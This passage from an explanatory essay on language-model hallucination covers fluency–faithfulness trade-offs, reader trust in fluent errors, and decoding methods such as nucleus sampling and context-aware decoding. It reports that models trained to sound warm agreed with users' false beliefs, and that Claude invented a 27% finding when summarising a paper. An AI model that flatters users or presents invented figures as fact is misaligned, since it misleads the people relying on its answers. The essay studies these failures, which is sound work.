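These results partly follow from the formula, so human ratings are a better test. Ratings were available for the machine translations and for a collection of translations by learners. Again, most correlations for individual sentences were negative. Across each whole collection, the correlation was +0.39 for the machine translations and close to zero (−0.09) for the learners' translations. Lim and colleagues suggest that the learners' result may reflect a ceiling effect, because well over 60% of the learners'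 sentences had full marks for each quality.

One of their examples shows how small the trade-off can be. They compared three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", each rated out of 25 for accuracy and for fluency. The version with "gab" ("gave") scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. A version with the exact verb for "issued" in a formal written tense scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. The third used the exact verb in an everyday tense and scored 24.3 for accuracy and 24.7 for fluency, less than one point below the maximum on each.

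The formula also may not explain the human ratings. In both collections, the correlation between the strength of a sentence's trade-off in the model's probabilities and its strength in the human ratings was almost exactly zero. The rating method may also have contributed to the trade-off in the human ratings. Raters marked errors by category, and someone who marked an awkward phrase as an accuracy error may not have marked it as a fluency error too. Most of the evidence still supports a trade-off among translations of the same sentence, but its cause remains unclear.

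### A hundred novels

In literature, the style of a translation matters as much as its content, so a conflict between fluency and faithfulness should be easier to find. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, analysed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. Human translators wrote some of the English versions, and the rest came from Google Translate and a small version of TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google.

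To measure fluency, they trained a program to distinguish novels originally written in English from translations. The program used only the order of the parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective, and was right 76% of the time. A paragraph counted as fluent if the program classified it as original English. To measure faithfulness, they used COMET-KIWI, a neural network that compares a translation with its source.

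The overall correlation between the two scores was only −0.04. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, which hid part of the negative relationship, much as sentence length does in the four-row example. Controlling for length gave these results:

| Translations | Correlation between fluency and faithfulness |
|---|---|
| All | −0.083 |
| Human | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

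These correlations are very small. Even at −0.083, the ranking on one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking on the other. With so many paragraphs, a correlation this weak can be statistically significant and still be useless for predicting whether a given fluent paragraph is unfaithful.

The fluency measure makes it hard to judge whether TranslateGemma's result shows that language models have escaped the trade-off. The English novels dated from 1800 to 1930, so the program may give low scores to fluent modern prose. Only 15% of TranslateGemma's paragraphs scored above the midpoint for fluency, compared with 28% of the human translations. Griebel and Underwood point out that COMET-KIWI, the faithfulness measure, may favour wording that stays close to the source, which would produce a negative correlation even if the freer translations kept the meaning. They also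 correlated scores across different paragraphs, which tests the trade-off less directly than comparing translations of the same paragraph.

### Do better models lose one quality as they gain the other?

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on progress in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, which compares models. They gave nine openly available models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and had them write the facts up as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, graded the results from 1 to 5. They gave it the facts to grade faithfulness, but only the names and other entities in those facts to grade fluency.

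| Model | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.96 | 3.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.94 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.90 | 4.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.84 | 4.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.77 | 4.09 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.46 | 3.49 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.12 | 2.84 |
| Tiny Aya | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.49 | 3.00 |

Across the nine models, faithfulness and fluency scores mostly rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7. If better models gained one quality by losing the other, the correlation would be negative. The two most faithful models scored lower on fluency than the next three, which resembles the pattern among the leading translation systems, but with only five models this could easily be chance.

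Faithfulness and fluency can also fall by very different amounts. When the two largest models switched from English to Upper Sorbian, their faithfulness fell from 4.97 to 4.85, while their fluency fell from 4.43 to 3.53. This is not a trade-off, because neither quality improved. The most likely explanation is that the models had seen far less Upper Sorbian than English.

The three smallest models became less faithful. Their faithfulness averaged only 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, partly because the grading rule also penalised answers in the wrong language and facts copied out as a raw list. Kochelka and colleagues also advise caution about the absolute fluency scores, because Kimi graded fluency about half a point more harshly than people did, and the difference varied by language. This harsher grading probably doesn't fully explain the 0.9-point drop.

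Older translation systems show that progress can still involve trading faithfulness for fluency. On unfamiliar kinds of text, Müller and colleagues' neural system was wrong more often than the statistical one, but its output was more fluent. Later systems improved on both qualities.

### Rewriting, copying and remembering

In summarisation, the conflict is usually between faithfulness and abstraction, which means how far a summary departs from the source's own wording. Every change of wording creates a chance to change the meaning, as the clinic source shows ("The clinic opened in March 2019 with 12 beds. Dr Osei runs it."):

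- "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened in March 2019" rearranges the source and remains fully supported.
- "Dr Osei runs a small clinic" adds a judgement. Twelve beds may be small for a hospital but not for a village clinic.
- "Dr Osei opened a small clinic in 2019" is the shortest version that keeps the year, but the source never names the person who opened the clinic.

All three are as fluent as the source. A summariser that becomes more faithful by copying more therefore becomes less abstractive, and perhaps less brief, but no less fluent. To find out whether a new method improves faithfulness other than by increasing copying, researchers need to compare it with a summariser that copies about as much.

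Fluency can matter more directly when an answer draws on several retrieved documents, because the model has to join statements that different people wrote for different purposes. Placing the statements side by side keeps each one supported but reads badly. Adding transitions makes the answer read better, but it can introduce a "because" or a "therefore" that none of the documents supports.

Relying on documents can also conflict with relying on memory. In *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) note that a model can often answer a question about a document from memory, so ordinary training examples may reward recall instead of reading. They built about 19,000 examples in which an invented document supports a wrong answer, such as the wrong author for a series of novels. A model can give the expected answer only by following the document.

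A three-billion-parameter model trained on these examples averaged 65.7 out of 100 on six other sets of questions about documents, compared with 62.4 for one trained on ordinary examples. On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, its score fell from 85.2 to 81.7. Training on both kinds of example avoided this drop and kept most of the gain, with scores of 85.3 on TriviaQA and 65.3 on the other sets. The drop therefore came from the choice of training data rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

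In the experiment with nine models, faithfulness was, surprisingly, only 0.05 points lower when the supplied facts were false than when they were true. In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 but wrote the historically correct year, 1620, so its sentence was true but unfaithful to the list.

### Avoiding mistakes by saying less

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a different conflict, between avoiding invalid output and achieving breadth. A model has breadth if it can produce every valid statement that wasn't in its training data. Breadth differs from fluency, since a model that only ever wrote "I am a language model" would be fluent and never wrong but have almost no breadth.

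In their setting, a model sees more and more valid examples and has to work out what else is valid. Suppose, for example, that the valid statements are whole numbers. Either all whole numbers are valid, including every negative one, or the valid numbers are all those at or above some lowest value, which is zero or below. The model doesn't know which.

A model can avoid mistakes forever by writing only new positive numbers, which are valid in every case. To achieve breadth, it must also decide which negative numbers to write. Suppose the lowest example so far is −50. If the valid numbers start at −50, then −51 is a hallucination. If they have no lowest value, a model that always stops at the lowest example it has seen will leave out infinitely many valid numbers. Any finite list of examples fits both possibilities, and no rule for choosing between them eventually gets every case right.

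Kalavasis and colleagues prove that models that write one token at a time cannot both avoid invalid output and cover the full range of valid statements when no number of valid examples would be enough to identify the full set. This includes most of the interesting cases. If breadth is not required, a model can always learn to avoid invalid output, provided that the possible sets of valid statements can be numbered one by one.

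Two results make the theorem less discouraging. First, breadth and validity become compatible if the training data also include invalid statements labelled as such. In the number example, it is enough to learn that −51 is invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a theoretical argument for using human feedback after pretraining, since a model can learn from feedback what not to write. Second, later researchers designed a method that eventually makes no mistakes and still covers a meaningful part, though not all, of what is valid.

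The theorem is useful mainly as a warning that a low error rate can hide a loss of coverage. A model can make fewer mistakes by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements, and its fluency score wouldn't reveal the difference. Abstention also reduces coverage. The theorem doesn't predict how often a chatbot errs, and no user needs a chatbot that can produce every true sentence.

### Training models to sound warm

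Developers adjust style for reasons other than fluency, and this too can affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained GPT-4o and four open models, the smallest with eight billion parameters, to sound friendlier. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy, informality and reassurance while keeping the content the same. They trained each model on the rewritten responses and compared it with the original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The training raised error rates on all four kinds of question, by amounts ranging from 4.9 percentage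 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine.

The increase also depended on what the user wrote along with the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
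| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The study's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions is lower, at 7.4 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but after allowing for length, the average increase in error rate was still 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become generally less capable. The most useful check was training three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates rose by at most three points and fell by as much as 13.

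The cold models are good evidence against a general conflict between style and accuracy, because training changed their style too, and they stayed about as accurate or became more so. The problem seems specific to warmth. People who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns their tone may also learn to avoid disagreement. If that is the cause, training on examples of people disagreeing kindly might help, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this.

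The experiment measured factuality rather than faithfulness, since the models had no source to follow. It used models from 2024 and a fairly simple form of training, so the size of the effect may differ in current chatbots. Simply instructing three of the models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect.

### If fluency now comes free

A common reply is that current models are fluent by default, so developers no longer have to give up faithfulness to get fluency. A good deal of evidence supports this for widely used languages. Even in the machine translations that Lim and colleagues analysed, from competitions held in 2023 or earlier, human raters gave more than half the sentences full marks for fluency. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, a judge that was stricter than people gave the largest models almost 5 for faithfulness in English and above 4 for fluency.

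The reply is less convincing for languages such as Upper Sorbian, which even large models write poorly. It also depends on what counts as fluent. A five-point scale can show that a translated novel is grammatical without showing whether it reads like a novel, and a literary translator would consider that difference essential.

When a model writes well, unsupported statements can usually be removed without damaging the prose. Suppose it writes "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds in March 2019 opposite the railway station", and the source supports everything except the location. Deleting the last four words makes the sentence faithful, and it reads just as well. The reader loses only the location, which happened to be true and might have been useful. Making summaries and answers faithful therefore reduces detail or coverage more often than fluency, provided that the model can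 tell which words to delete.

Translators have less freedom because they are supposed to keep everything. If they leave out the teacher's sex, the translation loses accuracy, but including it sometimes sounds odd. This is why the evidence for a direct conflict between faithfulness and fluency comes mainly from translation, and why it would be a mistake to assume that the same conflict explains an invented figure in a summary.

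## How readers respond to fluent errors

In April 2026, Claude summarised a paper on poetry and environmental change and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems by two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and contains neither the figure nor anything about memory. The summary read well, and a precise percentage makes a claim look as if somebody has checked it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) reports noticing the error only because the paper was Illingworth's own.

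Readers who didn't know the paper had no way to tell from the summary that the figure was invented.

### Why smooth prose looks like knowledge

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain rules, or maxims. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. People often break this maxim, but listeners normally presume that a speaker is following it. If a receptionist says that the clinic has 12 beds, the listener concludes that the receptionist is in a position to know. The lack of a hedge supports this conclusion, because someone less sure would have said "about a dozen, I think".

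A language model can write "12 beds" as smoothly without evidence for the number as with it, but readers still tend to assume the number is based on evidence, as it would have been if a receptionist had given it.

A hypothetical example shows how far fluency can mislead readers. Suppose that half the people who answer a certain question know the answer, and that 80% of those who know reply smoothly and in detail, compared with 20% of those who don't. A smooth, detailed reply then has an 80% chance of coming from someone who knows. Now suppose a chatbot is also right half the time, but gives smooth, detailed answers 98% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Its smooth, detailed answers are still only 50% likely to be right, so a reader who judges them as they would a person's will be 30 percentage points too confident.

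Readers can't easily replace the habit with a better one. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews how people decide whether to believe more familiar kinds of information and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. One way is to consider whether a claim's author is reliable. A chatbot learned from human authors, but none of them wrote its sentences, so there may be nobody whose reliability the reader can assess.

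### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Grice's maxim applies to speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is one. Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a chatbot's errors because it suggests a machine that misperceives the world but is trying to report what it perceived. In a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Scholars*, they conclude that chatbots "are not trying to convey information at all" and are bullshitting. They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced without concern for the truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

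The word "hallucination" matters in practice because investors, policymakers and the public mostly don't know how language models work, so they decide how to treat the technology partly on the basis of such metaphors.

In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) call "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" "mental metaphors", because each borrows a term from the way people talk about human minds. This is a problem for Hicks and colleagues, because indifference to the truth sounds like an attitude, and it isn't obvious that a program has attitudes. They could reply that they mean only the absence of concern, but a thermometer also has no concern for the truth, and people don't call its readings bullshit.

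A thermometer and a chatbot must differ in what produces their output. The temperature determines a thermometer's reading, whereas a pretrained model's next token depends on which text is likely. This connects the model's output to the truth indirectly, since likely text is often true. Developers can strengthen the connection by using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers when they can be verified, and by training models to voice uncertainty. "Indifferent to the truth" is therefore a fair description of pretraining but a less accurate one of a finished chatbot.

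Readers can be misled by a sentence whether or not anybody asserted it, so the dispute over assertion matters more for how they defend themselves. *New sources of inaccuracy* contrasts hallucinations with human misinformation, which researchers usually attribute to biased thinking, motivated reasoning or an intention to deceive. People who are good at spotting propaganda often start by asking who stands to gain. That question doesn't help with the poetry paper, because nobody stood to gain from the 27%.

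If a program can't be held to the maxim of quality, the duty to have evidence falls on the people who deploy and use it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives the best-known example. In 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief, which cited court cases that didn't exist. The lawyer who put the citations before a court was certainly asserting something, whatever ChatGPT was doing when it generated them. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, didn't object to lawyers using AI for help but fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

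A company can similarly be responsible for what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Both rulings assign blame without settling whether a program can assert anything. They came after the harm, so they are little help to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

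### What readers can tell from an answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. They showed each participant one screenshot of a question to a chatbot and its answer, randomly choosing whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
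|---|---|---|
| How should I care for a snake plant? | Water sparingly, in indirect sunlight or partial shade | Water every day, in direct sunlight |
| How fast does a 2 kg block accelerate under a force of 4 newtons, without friction? | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| What is the starting dose of labetalol for high blood pressure? | 100 mg twice daily | 500 mg twice daily |

Participants rated the answers from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of a right answer would give a higher rating than a random reader of a wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if correctness made no difference.

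Participants were more sceptical of answers about medicine than of answers about gardening or physics. Among those who saw some signal of the chatbot's confidence, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly from topic to topic. They seem to have been warier of medical answers in general, including correct ones, without being better at spotting the wrong ones.

These are first impressions from people who had no decision to make and no particular reason to look anything up. Most of them probably knew nothing about labetalol, which would explain why they couldn't judge the dose.

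*Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), from communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested people who had passed a quiz on the chatbot's topic and so should have been better at spotting errors. The researchers compared four kinds of chatbot, combining high or low fluency with the presence or absence of errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

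Knowledgeable readers may have noticed the errors despite the tie. The two chatbots differ in both style and accuracy, so the tie shows only that eloquence made up for any effect the errors had on the ratings. If errors lowered a chatbot's rating by one point and eloquence raised it by one, the ratings would be equal even if every reader had noticed every error. Still, the result should worry developers who train models on people's preferences, since improving the style could raise ratings as much as correcting the facts.

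Even people given criteria to apply can drift towards judging style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess several anonymised chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether evidence backs an answer). Each round changed both the tasks and the scoring method, so it is hard to tell which caused the drift. Because evaluators confuse these criteria, human ratings of faithfulness may partly measure fluency.

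Oliveira and colleagues conclude that error is "co-constructed" by the model's plausible text and the reader's mental shortcuts. This describes well how people come to believe an error, but it explains the error itself less convincingly, because the 27% figure was false before Illingworth read it.

### A friendly manner

Conversation gives readers further cues unrelated to evidence. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar recruited 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked one prompt from a list and received false information in reply, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an account from Penn State University, that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

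Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't detect emotions. In their account, a chatty reply makes this rule less likely to come to mind, which removes one of people's usual reasons to doubt the claim about ginger without giving them a new reason to believe it.

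All the information in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more willing to believe correct answers. If it does, the style raises trust in both true and false answers, which is good or bad depending on how often the chatbot is right.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each already showing a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants had a warm chatbot and others a neutral one, and all could check other sources. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong.

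The researchers had fixed this chatbot's answers in advance, so its warmth changed how people responded but not how accurate it was. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training models to be warm raised their error rates. A warm manner can therefore both add errors and make readers less likely to reject them, although no single experiment has measured the two effects together.

### Warnings

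The simplest remedy aimed at readers is a warning that the text may contain mistakes. In an early test, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to judge answers generated with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Some answers were accurate, and others contained a minor or major hallucination. Only some participants saw such a warning.

Participants rated accurate answers as the most truthful, those with minor hallucinations lower, and those with major ones lowest, so they could partly tell the answers apart. The warning slightly reduced belief in the hallucinations without significantly reducing belief in the accurate answers. But it had no effect on which answers people liked or shared, so errors could still spread to readers who never saw the warning.

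One of Liao and Sundar's verification conditions, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, didn't reduce trust on its own. Their experiment had eight groups of about 60 people each, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the 2024 study.

A general warning can't help readers tell which answers to doubt if it appears with every answer, right or wrong. At best, it makes people read more carefully, which exposes only the errors that conflict with something they already know. A more careful reader who had never seen the poetry paper would still have had no reason to question the 27%.

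### Confidence labels and sources

A label on each answer could avoid this problem by showing how confident the model is or where the information came from. Warren and colleagues designed their experiment to compare such labels. One group of participants saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five additions:

- "high" or "low" confidence, in small text under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
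- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons together with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again. In the first ratings, the type of label had only a slight effect on trust. It accounted for about 0.3% of the variation after allowing for the other factors, and many labels did no better than no label. The effect disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. Correctness then accounted for almost half of the variation, and a random reader of a right answer would have reported more trust than a random reader of a wrong one about 91% of the time, again assuming a bell curve.

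Confidence labels are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, so the labels weren't useless just because their effect vanished once people found out. Their small effect beforehand is a better reason for disappointment.

How people used the labels is more worrying. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to carry a high-confidence label. The label therefore contained no information. Among the participants who saw one, the average accuracy ratings were:

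| | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers with low confidence | 3.62 |

A meaningless label changed the ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. It also raised belief in wrong answers about as much as in right ones. A label that matched the model's real accuracy would presumably help a little, but an overconfident model's label would do harm, and readers can't tell from a single answer which kind of label they are seeing.

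Confidence labels may also mean different things to different people. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users, aged 16 to 29. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the proportion of the answer that was right, or the proportion that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who thinks 85% means the answer has been checked will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

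Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, participants trusted percentages less than any other label. This lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, because "85%" reminds readers that the answer might be wrong, which is easy to forget when the label is "high confidence".

Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when participants learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. The drop was largest for wrong answers with a high-confidence label. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err on the side of low confidence. But part of the larger drop may have occurred because the high-confidence label had already raised trust, so it had further to fall. Too much caution can also lead people to reject right answers. Highlighting uncertain passages had this effect in an earlier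 experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, though it also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

Participants who saw source icons with a confidence sentence gave the highest average rating for having enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the speech bubble. But they saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. The mere presence of the icons reassured them, although some appeared under wrong answers. Real links let readers inspect the sources, provided that the links exist and support the claim, which is a separate problem for systems that retrieve documents.

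### Who checks, and how

In Liao and Sundar's experiment, trust fell only among people who clicked to verify the information. Some participants had to press a verification button before they could continue, while others could choose whether to press one. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it, but they may have been more suspicious from the start, so their lower trust can't all be attributed to the button. Making the button compulsory avoids this problem, but pressing it many times a day would quickly become tiresome, and people might well stop reading what it shows them.

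The experiment also can't show whether the button made people more discerning, because no participant received a correct answer. A good verification tool should leave trust in correct answers intact, but a tool that lowered trust in every answer would have produced the same result here.

People report checking more often than this. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did. The other 95% or so said they did so sometimes, most commonly by searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or seeing what other people had written. About four in five said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, which includes only the errors they noticed.

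Yazan and colleagues found little sign that people check the answers most likely to be wrong, a habit that would make occasional checking sensible. They used a browser extension to record which pages participants visited, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories. Some participants checked every answer and others none, and the decision depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as how far they trusted chatbots, rather than on anything about the answer. Some of those who always checked wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, so they wasted effort on answers that were right. Participants earned only £0.10 per question, which may have discouraged checking, but people are rarely paid to check a chatbot's answers outside a study either.

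Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, whereas ordinary web searching didn't predict higher accuracy. This is a correlation, and people who think of asking another chatbot may simply be more skilled at using them. The comparison itself may plausibly help, since two models that make up an answer will often give different ones, although models that learned the same mistake from the same web pages will both repeat it. Comparing chatbots was one of the least common checks in the questionnaire.

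Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching the web made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. They also describe a study of medical questions in which participants could consult both a chatbot and the web. Those who searched agreed less blindly with the chatbot and answered more accurately, but overall accuracy was still lower than among people who had no AI.

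Illingworth asks the chatbot for the original source of a claim and then looks at it, which takes about two minutes. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. At that rate, someone who reads 20 answers a day would have to check about 18 of them. Checking even one claim in each would take about 36 minutes, which could easily be more time than the chatbot saved.

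## Reducing hallucination by changing how words are chosen

A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into tokens. Developers can change this rule without retraining the model, so a better rule might reduce hallucination without the expense of retraining. Researchers have proposed dozens of such rules.

One token from the clinic example is enough to compare most of them. The source gives the clinic 12 beds. Suppose a model has written "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with" and is choosing among three continuations. (Each counts as one token here, although "a dozen" would really be at least two.)

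| Probability of | "12" | "20" | "a dozen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the source in the prompt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Without the source | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The second row is the model's guess from memory. "20" is false, while "a dozen" is as accurate as "12".

### Greedy choice, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it writes "12" every time. Because it looks only one token ahead, it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.4, while another token has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first pair, which has a probability of 0.24, even though the second has 0.36. Beam search finds the second pair because it keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step.

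Highly probable text isn't always good. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, keeping 32 partial texts at each step, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition made the next one more probable. Sampling from the full set of probabilities instead produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". The model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability. If together they have a 2% chance of being chosen at each step, a 200-token text will contain about four of them, and each can make the text that follows incoherent.

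Nucleus sampling, the remedy from Holtzman and colleagues, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a threshold, p. It then rescales the probabilities in that set and draws from it. With the source in the prompt and p at 0.9, the correct "12" and the false "20" together reach the threshold, so the rule discards "a dozen", which is also correct. The model then writes "12" two times in three and "20" one time in three.

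Lowering p to 0.6 would leave only "12". Another common control, temperature, sharpens or flattens the model's probability distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "20" is rarer but still possible.

Random choice varies facts as well as wording, so it adds errors along with variety. It can replace "opened" with "started out", which makes the prose less monotonous, but it can also replace "12" with "20". Which rule is better depends on the task. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) recommends searching for the most probable text when the input tightly constrains the output, as in translation, and sampling when the task needs creativity. A chatbot that discusses a document is constrained by the document but also needs some creativity.

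### Less randomness later in the sentence

The start of a sentence can usually go many ways without being false. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing, but the next few words can make the sentence wrong. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, therefore designed factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers the threshold as a sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is:

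pₜ = the larger of ω and p × λ^(t−1)

Here p is the starting threshold, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor that preserves some variety. The threshold returns to p after every full stop.

With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third, and it reaches its floor of 0.3 at the twelfth. In "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds", the number is roughly the tenth token, where the threshold is 0.35. The probability of "12" alone exceeds that, so the model can't write "20". But if the sentence began "The 12-bed clinic", the number would be the second token and "20" would still come up a third of the time. The method assumes that facts come late in a sentence, which is often but not always true.

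Lee and colleagues tested the method on models that continued a prompt from memory. They counted the names, dates and other entities in the output that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The results below are for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and accurate prompts.

| Rule | Entities not in the article | Variety (0 to 1) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
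| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling made nearly as few errors as greedy decoding and repeated itself much less, but its output was over a third less varied than that of ordinary nucleus sampling. In a larger model, with 530 billion parameters, ordinary nucleus sampling still produced a higher share of unsupported entities than greedy decoding (33.3% compared with 20.9%). This difference supports the surveys that attribute hallucination to sampling over the one that attributes it to greedy choice, at least for models of that period.

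### Amplifying the effect of the source

Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the two rows of the clinic table. At every step, the program runs the model once with the source and once without it, then favours the tokens that the source made more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, define the new score of each token as:

(1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without it

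A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability, and α is the strength of the adjustment. The formula is equivalent to taking each token's probability with the source, multiplying it by (probability with the source ÷ probability without it)^α, and rescaling so the results add up to 1.

At strength 1, "12" gets 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 3.6, "20" gets 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15, and "a dozen" gets 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.03. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. CAD has cut the false number from 0.30 to 0.04, but it has also cut the correct paraphrase from 0.10 to 0.01, because that phrase was fairly likely even without the source. CAD therefore tends to stay close to the source's wording.

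Shi and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the source contradicts the model's memory. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a passage with a different name, so an answer that is faithful to the passage is factually wrong. LLaMA-30B gave the faithful answer to 9.6% of these questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. On news summaries, CAD raised an automatic score for factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8.

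When the passages were unaltered, CAD lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having seen these questions in training, but the same problem later appeared in other models.

### Comparing layers and rewarding similarity

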